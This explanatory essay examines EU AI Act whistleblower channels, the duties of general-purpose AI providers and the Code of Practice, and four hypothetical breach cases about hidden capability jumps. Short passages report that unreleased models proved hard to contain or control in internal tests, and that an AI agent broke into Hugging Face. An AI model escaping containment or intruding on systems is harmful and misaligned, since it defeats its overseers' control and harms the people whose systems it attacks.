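# EU AI Act whistleblower channels as a source of information on frontier AI capabilities

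## Hidden capability jumps and the EU rules on insider reports

Among other things, the European Union's AI Act sets duties for companies that build the most capable AI models. Since November 2025, people who work for or with those companies have had an anonymous online tool for reporting breaches of the Act to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Since August 2026, EU whistleblower law has prohibited employers from punishing people who make such reports. The tool and the legal protection are meant to help enforce the Act, but the authorities might also learn from the reports how far AI has advanced inside the companies, which outsiders mostly learn when the companies choose to tell them.

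Anyone can use an online form to tell the EU that a company's best internal model is far ahead of anything the public knows about, but legal protection covers only reports of breaches. The Act does not make it a breach to have a very good model. An employee who reports one is therefore protected only if the company has broken a legal duty, or if the employee has reasonable grounds to think it has.

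### The gap between internal and public models

Here, a capability jump means a large gain in what a developer's best model can do, compared with what the developer has told outsiders. The comparison matters because an insider has nothing to reveal about even a huge gain if the developer immediately puts the improved model on sale and publishes its test results.

Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* analyses the gains of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic, and its title gives the size of the jump. Anthropic disclosed the gains and attributed them to human research, without significant help from AI. It withheld the details because they were sensitive, and conceded that its evidence for this attribution was what it was "least able to substantiate publicly". So even after a company announces a jump, its employees can know things about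 it that outsiders very much want to know.

The most direct account of a current gap between unreleased and released models comes from the news site Axios. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they sell, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. They also say that staff are debating whether to stop releasing frontier models and use them only for the company's own work, known as internal deployment. Some staff want the companies to stop training new models altogether. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that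 keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that the stronger models exist.

Mills gives no figure for how much stronger the unreleased models are, and people who talk to a reporter about their fears are not a random sample of staff. Some public evidence supports the claim, though. A mathematician at Anthropic resolved the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem open for more than 150 years, while working with a research version of Claude that the company has not released. Mills also attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers, to unreleased models. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, describes the intruder as an AI agent running on two OpenAI models. Outsiders thus learned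 of hidden models once because a company had a success to publicize and once because something went wrong, and they can't depend on either happening.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) offers better measurement, but with large gaps. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. Anthropic invited it to examine whether AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

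METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks that a computer can grade. On Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index, the estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) puts METR's central finding more plainly, saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023.

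The public cannot check this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that the company had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material could accelerate other AI developers. Bot Mutiny reports that the missing items include key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

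Anthropic's reason for redacting is legitimate, since a rival could use such information. METR measured pace and did not show that Anthropic has a secret model of any particular strength. But its assessment establishes that some facts bearing directly on capability are known to almost nobody except Anthropic's staff and one outside evaluator.

A smaller episode from the same review shows an employee's dilemma most clearly. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall acceleration above two seemed plausible. METR calculated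 from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and judged that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

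The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but an employee who had read both versions would have known that it gave readers too calm an impression. It is not obvious whether that breaches EU law, and an employee who wanted to report it would have to judge whether it does.

This matters most to people with short timelines, who expect transformative AI (AI that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution) by about 2030. "AI 2027" presents a scenario with such a timeline. If transformative AI is 25 years away, six months of undisclosed progress is 2% of the time left to prepare. Some forecasts now put it in 2027 or 2028. If it arrives at the end of 2027, six months is almost half of the time left, counting from December 2026. And if METR is right about the doubling, six months of work at Anthropic now produces roughly what a year of work used to. People who think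 these forecasts are far too early will feel less urgency, but the arithmetic explains why those who accept them care so much about delays that would look trivial in most industries.

The two November accounts also depended on sources that could easily be lost. Mills relied on people willing to talk to a journalist about their employer. METR relied on an invitation, and noted that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An insider could make a protected report to a regulator without going through a journalist or getting the company's consent.

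### The AI Act and the AI Office

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. Its duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever that company is based. Anthropic and OpenAI are therefore providers, although both are headquartered in San Francisco.

The relevant part of the Act covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every GPAI provider must document certain information and provide it to the authorities or to the businesses that build on its model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content it used for training.

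Models with systemic risk are the most capable class of GPAI models, and their providers have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The presumption is based on the amount of computing used to train a model, which is far easier to count than what the model can do. The extra duties are meant to address large-scale harm. The Commission's examples include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control over AI. The employees in Mills's account worry about several of these dangers.

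The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of GPAI models. Soares reports that the office had 145 staff in six teams in July 2026, with 38 on the AI safety team. The outside experts who help it include a Scientific Panel of 60 independent specialists, and METR also provides technical assistance.

The Act states its duties in general terms, so a Code of Practice from July 2025 details how a provider can meet them. The code is voluntary, and a provider may show compliance in other ways. It has chapters on transparency and copyright, and a longer one on safety and security for models with systemic risk.

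The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that under that last chapter, a signatory must write a framework for managing systemic risk, including a forecast of when its models will pass the highest risk tier they have reached so far. The AI Office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its completion. Before releasing a model, the signatory must also send the AI Office a Model Report on the model's capabilities, risks and safeguards. The public receives at most summaries of these documents.

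A capability can therefore be hidden from the public but known to the AI Office. An insider who reports the contents of an accurate Model Report tells the office nothing new. Insiders' information is more useful when the Model Report is wrong or incomplete, or when none exists because the company has not released the model.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has signed none of it. Meta still has to obey the Act, but it has not committed to using the code to prove that it does.

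### The Whistleblower Directive and the three dates

The Whistleblower Directive (Directive (EU) 2019/1937) predates the AI Act. It requires each member state to pass its own law, to a common standard, protecting people who report breaches of EU law in listed areas, so the details differ from country to country. Employers may not dismiss, demote, harass or otherwise penalise someone for a report. The protection also covers contractors, shareholders, job applicants and former staff. People who report are protected even if they turn out to be wrong, provided they had reasonable cause to believe that the information was true and that it showed a breach. A breach can be an unlawful act or omission, or one that follows the letter of the law but defeats its purpose. Koivula, of the Future of Life Institute, and Koch, of the AI Whistleblower Initiative, have written a guide to how the directive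 fits with the AI Act.

The Directive's original list of laws did not include the AI Act, which did not exist in 2019. Article 87 of the Act applies the Directive to reports of infringements of the Act and to the people who make them, in a single sentence that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces online as *Article 87*. That sentence does not settle whether risks arising solely from internal deployment would qualify, an uncertainty that Koivula and Koch flag. The question will matter a great deal if companies start keeping their best models for themselves, as some people in Mills's account propose.

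On 24 November 2025, the Commission opened its whistleblower tool, which lets people with a professional connection to a provider write to the AI Office anonymously (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). The Whistleblower Directive did not yet cover reports about the AI Act, and the Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025) noted that protection against retaliation would begin only on 2 August 2026. Until then, a reporter's main safeguard was confidentiality (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). A few concerns about AI might have had protection anyway, because the Directive already covered product safety, consumer protection and data protection.

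On 2 August 2026 Article 87 brought in the Directive. The same day, the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duties of GPAI providers. Those duties had applied since 2 August 2025, but for a year the Commission could not formally investigate a provider, order it to change anything or fine it. For more than eight months, then, people could send in reports about GPAI providers without the Directive behind them, to an office that had no means of compelling a provider to act. (Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.)

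### From an insider's knowledge to public knowledge

When Mills's article appeared, the tool, the protection and the enforcement powers had all been in place for almost four months. An engineer at one of these companies might see test scores far above anything the company has published. To make the scores the subject of a protected report, the engineer has to connect them to a breach, such as the company's failure to do a required risk assessment. The engineer could then report through the AI Office's tool or to an authority in a member state. Protection also depends on the engineer's contract and place of work, and an engineer in California cannot assume that a European directive applies there.

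If the report arrives, the AI Office still has to act on it officially, with a small staff, and the company may dispute the facts. Even if the office confirmed everything the engineer wrote, the public might hear nothing, because the Commission has promised to treat what it receives through the tool confidentially. This doesn't matter to an engineer who only wants the regulator to know, but people who want the world to know how far AI has come also need the information to be made public.

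## How the AI Office's whistleblower tool works

The tool is an online form with a mailbox attached. An insider submits a report with any documents and later returns to the mailbox to read the AI Office's replies. Koivula and Koch report that the chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting of the Code of Practice had recommended a dedicated channel to the AI Office. Without one, the obvious place to report was a national authority, and some national authorities do not accept anonymous reports. Mainoo and Mukhi (2026) note in *Whistleblowing in Focus* that reports sent through the tool go directly to the AI Office instead.

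### Who may use it

Anyone who uses the tool must have a professional connection to a company that the AI Office supervises. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025) quotes the Commission's FAQ, which lists current and former employees, self-employed collaborators, shareholders, and members of a company's administrative, management or supervisory bodies. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at frontier AI companies, describes eligibility more broadly in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), where it includes anyone who learned the information in a professional context, such as contractors and suppliers. By that test, an outside evaluator who examines an unreleased model under contract could use the tool, but a customer who gets a strange answer from a chatbot could not.

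The AI Office cannot reliably check an anonymous reporter's connection to an AI provider, so in practice the report itself has to show that the writer had inside knowledge.

The company can be a provider of GPAI models or of certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as a chatbot. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, lists the main systems that the AI Office supervises directly: those made by the same company or group as the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms or search engines. The Commission's pages differ on whether people connected to deployers (organisations that use AI systems) may also report. The difference hardly matters for hidden capabilities, because the people who know about those work for or with the model's developer.

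Whistleblowers do not have to live or work in the EU. Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* and AIWI both point out that AI workers in the United States can use the tool, although the EU cannot protect them from retaliation there.

### From submission to feedback

Whistleblowers can report in any official EU language, including English, so most lab staff can write in the language they work in. The European Commission accepts supporting documents, and the Law Society of Ireland quotes it as saying that information may come "in any relevant format".

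Koivula and Koch advise whistleblowers to give a dated, chronological account, to stick to facts rather than interpretation, and to name the rule they think the company is breaking. An engineer who has seen startling test scores would need to state which model produced them, on which test and when, and which duty the company has neglected. Identifying the duty is likely to be the hardest part for someone who is not a lawyer.

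After submitting a report, the reporter can exchange messages with the AI Office through the secure inbox without giving a name. An official can learn very little from a bare claim that a model scored 90% on an internal test, but can use the inbox to ask how hard the test was, what the previous model scored, and whether a document exists that would confirm the result. The reporter can also follow the progress of the case there.

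According to Pingen, who gives the most detailed timetable, the AI Office promises to confirm receipt of a report within seven working days and to tell the whistleblower within fourteen working days whether it has the authority to handle the case. It also promises feedback on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

If someone had sent a report on 24 November 2026, the day Mills's article appeared, the AI Office would have had until 3 December to confirm receipt and until 14 December to decide whether it was competent to handle the report. Feedback would be due in late February 2027, or in late May in an exceptional case. The office can act on a report before it gives feedback, so these dates do not show how fast it would respond to an emergency. Three months is still a long wait for a reporter who expects advanced AI soon.

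Sources disagree slightly about the first deadline. Pingen gives it as seven working days, which is at least nine calendar days, while AIWI gives it as seven days and does not mention the fourteen-day step. Under the Whistleblower Directive, national authorities must acknowledge a report within seven days (not specified as working days) unless the reporter asks them not to. If Pingen is right, the AI Office has given itself slightly longer than national authorities get. This difference matters much less than the months-long wait for feedback.

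### Who sees the report

According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members receive all reports, and the AI Office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. Pingen adds that the office restricts internal access to reports and uses certified encryption. The European Commission says it has documented internal procedures for protecting whistleblowers' identities.

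The AI Office has also voluntarily promised to meet the confidentiality standard that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI calls this promise unprecedented for an EU-level body and believes the tool exceeds the usual standard for EU-level channels, including the channel for the EU's digital markets and online platform laws.

AIWI advised on the drafting of the tool's policies and communications, so it is not a neutral judge of these rules. Its *Engagement and Advocacy* lists anonymous reporting, strict confidentiality and a dedicated team among the features that match AIWI's own recommendations. However, AIWI describes its input as limited and acknowledges that it cannot verify the protections in practice. The written rules look good, but the public has no independent evidence of how well the AI Office follows them.

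### When the information identifies its source

Encryption stops outsiders from reading a report on its way to the AI Office, and anonymity keeps the reporter's name out of it. Neither protects the reporter if the information itself points to them. If only eight people at a company have seen a test result, and the company finds out that the AI Office knows the result, it has eight suspects. One more detail, such as a date or a phrase from a meeting, may narrow the list to two or three.

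For example, only the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report gave the company's central estimate of how much AI had sped up its research. Before METR's review, anyone who passed that estimate to a regulator would have revealed that they had read the private version or spoken to someone who had. An employee who reported only that the public version seemed too reassuring would have revealed much less about themselves, but the AI Office would have had much less to check.

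Follow-up questions make this problem worse. Each answer makes the report easier to verify but can also narrow down who could have written it. The reporter may be the only one who can tell which details could identify them, since an official in Brussels does not know who was invited to a particular meeting in San Francisco.

Article 16 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) forbids national authorities from disclosing a whistleblower's identity, or any information from which it could be deduced, to anyone beyond authorised staff without the whistleblower's explicit consent. The AI Office has adopted this standard, so it should treat a test result that few people know about as identifying information and ask the whistleblower before passing it on.

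If the reporter refuses, the office may find it hard to confront the company with the information. It might instead request all of the company's recent test results, rather than the one in the report. The company may still suspect a whistleblower if the request is unexpected.

Collecting evidence can expose a reporter before the report reaches the AI Office. Koivula and Koch warn that employers may monitor work email and devices, and that a company might detect a screenshot. They consider it safer to photograph the screen with a personal device with its Wi-Fi off. They also advise reporters to get legal advice first, not to delete files, and to plan for suddenly losing access to work systems. These precautions don't help if the company logs who opens a document and only a few people have opened it.

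These risks are worse for reports about capabilities than for many other reports. Hundreds of employees might know that a company has no proper copyright policy, and any of them could report it without standing out. A report of a capability jump is most valuable in the first days or weeks, when very few people know about the jump. An insider can wait until more colleagues know, but by then the report may add little to what the company is about to announce.

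### The two complaint channels

The AI Office also runs two complaint channels. The AI Act Complaint Tool is for people and organisations in general, while the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) is for companies that build AI systems on another company's model. Articles 53 to 55 of the AI Act, which contain the main duties of general-purpose AI providers, mark the boundary between the two channels.

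| Channel | Who may use it | What it covers | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to the company | GPAI models, and AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly | Yes |
| AI Act Complaint Tool | Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has infringed the Act | AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, but not Articles 53 to 55 | No |
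| Downstream providers' channel | Companies that build AI systems on another company's GPAI model | Articles 53 to 55 only, for models on the EU market | No |

Both complaint channels require complainants to give their names and contact details. Someone who uses the Complaint Tool fills in a web form with a detailed description of the alleged infringement and the country where it happened. The AI Office may refer the complaint to a national authority, but only with the complainant's consent. A downstream provider has to sign and email a form, explaining why it qualifies and giving reasons for its complaint.

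According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, the downstream channel's privacy statement allows the Commission to keep personal data for ten years after it closes the file. The company that a complaint is about can see the file to defend itself. PPC Land expects this to discourage companies from complaining about a supplier they depend on. These terms do not necessarily apply to the whistleblower tool, but they show why a named complaint would be a poor choice for an employee who fears exposure.

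The AI Office is unlikely to learn of a hidden capability jump through either complaint channel. A member of the public who suspects that a developer has skipped a risk assessment for its GPAI model cannot use the Complaint Tool, because that duty is in Article 55, which the tool does not cover. A downstream company can complain about a breach of that duty, but it normally sees only the models that the developer sells. Of the three channels, only the whistleblower tool is designed for people who know what a developer has not yet shown its customers.

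### Reporting a capability without a breach

When the tool opened, the Commission asked for information on practices that may violate the Act and also on "other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust", according to that day's FAQ, which AIWI quotes. Blueprint for Free Speech quotes the same phrase and adds that the channel would accept reports about how AI companies govern themselves internally.

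The Commission's current page for the tool has narrower wording. It refers to "harmful practices or other violations", and the word "other" suggests that the harmful practices should also be violations. Latvijas Banka still lists harmful practices and suspected infringements as alternatives. The change does not prove that the AI Office would now reject a report it would have accepted in 2025, but an insider relying on the broad invitation will no longer find it on the main page.

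Some serious risks involve no breach of the law. LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, argues that this is especially plausible in AI because the technology moves much faster than legislation. It compares AI with Napster, a music-sharing service founded in 1999, whose legality was unclear until the courts ruled on it. LawAI also describes a hypothetical company that trains a model stronger than any of its competitors' models, which is not in itself a breach.

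Under the launch wording, an employee of that company could have reported the model if its abilities posed a danger, for example because the company could not reliably contain it. High scores on a mathematics test would fit that wording less easily, since they do not obviously endanger anyone's rights or health. The tool does not technically block either report. AIWI believes the AI Office can assess a concern and give feedback whether or not the concern amounts to a violation. The office can also advise on whether the tool is the right channel, and refer cases outside its remit to national authorities. It is unclear which national authority would want a report about an American company that had built an extremely capable model without breaking any rules.

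AIWI thinks insiders could also use the tool to find out whether they should be worried. An employee may not know whether a result is alarming or triggers a legal duty, and the AI Office has specialists who might. But describing a secret result to the AI Office discloses it, even if the employee only wants to ask a question. AIWI runs a separate service, Third Opinion, where insiders can anonymously ask experts questions without revealing confidential information.

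The AI Office's broad invitation to submit reports does not widen whistleblowers' legal protection, so a person reporting a hidden model is safest if the report identifies a duty the company seems to have broken.

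## When a hidden capability is a breach of the AI Act

A report of a hidden capability shows a breach of the AI Act only if it also shows that the company failed in some duty, for instance by sending a notice late, skipping a test or giving the AI Office a false answer. The Act does not forbid a company to have a stronger model than the public knows about, or require it to tell the public how capable its models are.

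### Duties in the Act

Most of the relevant duties are in three articles, available online as *Article 52* and *Article 53* (European Commission) and *Article 55* (Future of Life Institute). Articles 91 and 101 add a duty that applies when the AI Office asks questions.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk without delay, and within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or the provider learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act, although only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively. Under the guidelines, the notification should include the estimated training compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 operations, and an explanation of how the provider estimated it. The AI Office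 can't learn from this information what the model can do. The provider needs to add benchmark results, actual or forecast, only if it wants to argue that the model is not among the most advanced despite its compute.

Under Article 52, a company may not have to report a jump in capability, because the European Commission currently treats only compute thresholds as triggers for a notice. Suppose a company finds a much better training method and matches the world's best models with 8 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Under the Commission's reading, the company would not have to report the model, though the Commission could still designate it as one with systemic risk. A court might read the duty more broadly, because the article refers to models with capabilities at the level of the most advanced ones.

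Article 53 requires a model's provider to keep up-to-date technical documentation, including the results of the model's evaluation, but the provider has to hand it over only when the AI Office asks. The provider must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. A provider that hid a released model's capabilities from those businesses could breach that duty, even if it had told the AI Office everything.

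Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Their providers must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

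A jump in a model's capabilities can put a company in breach of Article 55 even if the company's practices stay the same. Tests that were hard enough for last year's model may be too easy for this year's, and security that keeps out ordinary criminals may be inadequate for a model that a foreign government would want to steal.

Article 91 lets the AI Office request information from a provider, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider whose answer is incorrect, incomplete or misleading. A company could therefore write nothing false and still break the rule by leaving out a test result that the question covered. The duty covers only what the office asked for. The AI Office sent its first formal requests to GPAI providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

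### What signatories tell the AI Office

The Act leaves a lot open, including how often a company should test a model and what it should volunteer. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, fill in much of this detail for companies that sign the Code's safety chapter. The chapter has ten commitments, divided into numbered measures. These are the ones that give the AI Office information about capabilities:

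| Measure | What the signatory provides | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 and 1.4 | A framework with forecasts of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier it has reached | Within five business days of confirming the framework or an update |
| 7.1 | A description of the model's capabilities, how it differs from the company's other released models, and its use in developing other models | In the Model Report, by the day of release |
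| 7.3 | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risk, and an outline of how more advanced models may differ | In the Model Report |
| 7.5 | Developments that change the wider risk picture, such as a new architecture that greatly improves capabilities | In the Model Report |
| 7.6 and 7.7 | Updates to the Model Report | Within five business days of confirming the update |
| 9.3 | Initial reports of serious incidents | Two to fifteen days after learning of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |
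| 10.1 | Detailed records of evaluations | On request |

The company may send its full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim report and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. The interim report must justify the release but need not include the full test results.

The forecasts in Measure 1.1 come closest to a formal warning of a capability jump. They estimate when the company will have a model above a given tier, whether or not it releases that model. Their value depends on the tiers, which each company defines for itself. Measure 4.1 requires only that the tiers be measurable, be defined in terms of capabilities, and include at least one above what the model has reached. A forecast may also be a range of dates or a probability distribution, which makes it hard to prove wrong.

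Measure 1.2 requires testing during development as well as before release. The company chooses trigger points, such as a certain amount of training compute or a stage of development, and runs lighter tests when it reaches them. The tests can be automated and need not meet the standards for a full evaluation. The company has to justify the trigger points in its framework, but it doesn't have to send each result to the AI Office as it comes in.

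If a test in March reveals a jump in a model's capabilities and the company releases the model in September, the AI Office may not see the result until September. It could learn sooner if it asked or if the company updated its framework. An insider who wrote to the office in March could give it six months' warning, but the company would not necessarily have broken any rule by staying silent until the release.

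### What it means to break a voluntary code

A company that breaks a measure of the Code doesn't automatically break the Act, and Samwald and colleagues state that keeping to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, writes that signing the Code creates a presumption of compliance, but Articles 53 and 55 reserve that presumption for companies that follow harmonised standards. These are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request.

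A signatory that departs from a measure in the Code can still argue that it met the underlying duty by other adequate means, and the European Commission will assess that argument. The Commission focuses its enforcement on whether signatories follow the Code, so a departure is likely to get its attention even if the company has a good argument. It may also lower a fine because a company adhered to the Code.

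This mattered less before 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office would, for the first year only, treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith, and not as having broken the Code.

Meta has not signed the Code, so it has no commitment to file a Model Report, but the European Commission expects non-signatories to explain how they comply with the Act, for instance by comparing their measures with the Code's. The Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* list these explanations among the documents that companies should submit to the AI Office, so an insider at Meta could still report a false one. Non-signatories may also receive more requests for information, including about changes to their models.

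A useful whistleblower report connects a departure from the Code to a breach of the Act. Saying that a company did not update its Model Report describes a departure from Measure 7.6 of the Code. Adding that this was because the company never tested the improved model also describes a breach of Article 55 of the Act, which requires the company to evaluate the model whether or not it signed the Code.

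### Case A: a large training run and no notice

A company is training a model that it plans to sell in the EU. The run passes 10^25 operations, and six weeks later the company still hasn't notified the Commission.

This is a breach because the company had two weeks to notify the European Commission from the day the run passed the threshold, even if the total took it by surprise. Its notice is four weeks late. The Commission describes a failure to notify as a breach of Article 52, and can itself designate the model as one with systemic risk.

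A company that has reserved thousands of chips for months is unlikely to cross the compute threshold unexpectedly. The Commission expects providers to estimate total training compute before the main training run starts, and to send the notice within two weeks if the estimate is above the threshold. If the run took 60 days to reach the threshold, the notice was due by day 14 at the latest. Six weeks after the crossing, on day 102, it would be at least 88 days late on the Commission's reading.

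The company has few defences. The Commission accepts estimates with an error margin of 30%, so a company whose run reached 1.1 × 10^25 might honestly have estimated 0.9 × 10^25, but a run of 5 × 10^25 is too large for that defence. The company could also argue that the model poses no systemic risk, but it has to do so in the notice, and its other duties still apply in the meantime.

A more promising defence is that the company has already notified the Commission of the model. The Commission treats everything a company develops from one large initial training run as the same model, so a company that trains a notified model further apparently doesn't need to send a second notice, however much the model improves.

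An engineer may know the compute figure but not what the legal department has sent to the AI Office. The engineer needs to report only the figure and the date, with some reason to think that the notice is missing, because the office can check its own records. The report would reveal the size of the training run, but the office would still have to find out what the model can do.

### Case B: a better model and an old report

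A company releases a model with an accurate Model Report. It then trains the model further until it is far more capable, and doesn't update the report.

If customers can use the improved version, the company has departed from the Code, because Measure 7.6 requires it to finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before putting such a change on the market. If the company has kept the improved version to itself, it has a "reasonable amount of time", for which the Code sets no number of days.

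A signatory must also update the reports on its most capable released models at least every six months. It may skip an update if the model's capabilities have not changed, if the company will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as no riskier than one it has already assessed. A company that has greatly improved its model can't claim the first exemption, but it could use an upcoming release to justify a short delay.

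Measure 7.6 requires an update when something has materially undermined the company's reasons for considering the risks acceptable, and it lists a material change in capabilities as an example. The company might argue that its reasons still hold because the improvement has nothing to do with danger. It could reasonably say so if the model had become much better at translating poetry, but it would have a much harder time if the improvement were in biology, hacking or AI research, all of which Samwald and colleagues link to systemic risk.

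The company has probably broken the Code, but whether it has also broken the Act depends on its testing and documentation. The European Commission considers the improved version to be the same model, and expects providers to assess and mitigate a model's risks continuously. If the company never tested the improved version for dangerous capabilities, it has very likely breached Article 55. If it tested the model but didn't add the results to its technical documentation, it has breached Article 53. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* also says that a signatory's documentation must reflect any material changes.

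The case is least clear when the company tested the model, reduced the risks and recorded everything, but didn't send the update. It could claim to have met the Act's duties by other means, since Article 53 requires it to provide the documentation only on request. But an undisclosed assessment is a poor substitute for a report meant to let the AI Office check the company's reasoning. An insider could therefore make a credible complaint, though it wouldn't be certain that the company had breached the Act.

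Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025, which could excuse even the worst version for now. The Commission applies that deadline to such a model's whole life, so further training doesn't bring it forward. An insider should find out which original training run the improved model comes from, because conduct that would already be a breach for a newer model may not yet be one for an older model.

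### Case C: a missing test result

Shortly before a model's release, a company's testers find that it gives a novice substantial help in making a biological weapon. The company signs off on a Model Report that omits the result.

A company that has signed the Code of Practice clearly departs from it by leaving a relevant biological weapons result out of its report to the AI Office. Every signatory must assess the risk of biological weapons, and Measure 7.3 requires the report to include all evaluation results relevant to understanding systemic risk. The report must also explain how the company ran and scored the tests, and give at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The company can't redact the result from the AI Office's copy as a trade secret, because Measure 7.7 allows redactions only where national security law requires them.

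Under the Act, the company's response to the result matters most. A company that released the model without doing anything about the danger broke its duty to mitigate systemic risks. One that added effective safeguards and recorded the test in its technical documentation has a better defence, because Article 55 doesn't mention Model Reports. It would still have to explain how it could use a report that left out the most worrying evidence to demonstrate compliance.

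A request for information could remove the doubt. If the AI Office asks for all biological test results and the company leaves this one out again, the Commission can act on the incomplete answer whether or not the company signed the Code. An insider's report can prompt such a request by showing the office what to ask for.

Few omissions are this clear-cut, because companies have discretion over how they measure capabilities. Martino Lena gives an example from OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a dangerous request during a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success because it assumed the model could have done the task. Counting refusals as failures would give a lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena argues that the Code lets providers decide what is relevant and how to describe it, so a company can meet its requirements while disclosing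 little.

The Code limits this discretion. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test because it refuses most of the tasks, and a version without safeguards scores 80%. A Model Report that gave only the lower score would leave out a relevant result, because Measure 7.3 calls for a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out. But if the company never ran the test without safeguards, it has no result to omit, and an insider would have to argue that the testing itself fell short of the state of the art, which is much harder to show than an omitted result.

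The insider also has to know what the Model Report contains. A tester who has seen the result but not the report may only suspect that the company left the result out. As with a missing notice, the AI Office can compare the tester's information with its own copy of the report.

Leaving the result out of the *public* summary would be much less serious. Measure 10.2 requires a summary only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risk, and lets companies remove sensitive commercial information. This matters for Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, whose public version METR found too reassuring about how much AI had sped up the company's research. An employee's strongest complaint under the Act would be that the AI Office had also received the reassuring version instead of the company's real estimate. No public evidence suggests that this happened.

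### Case D: a secret model and truthful filings

A company has an unreleased model that greatly speeds up its research. It has told the AI Office the truth in every document it has filed, and no deadline has passed.

The speed-up is not a breach. The company could breach the Act only by failing to evaluate or secure the unreleased model, and only if the Act covers unreleased models. If it does, the company must test the model and reduce its risks, but may keep using it once it has done both. For people who expect AI to transform society soon, this is the most important of the four cases, but it is also the one in which an insider has the least to report as a breach.

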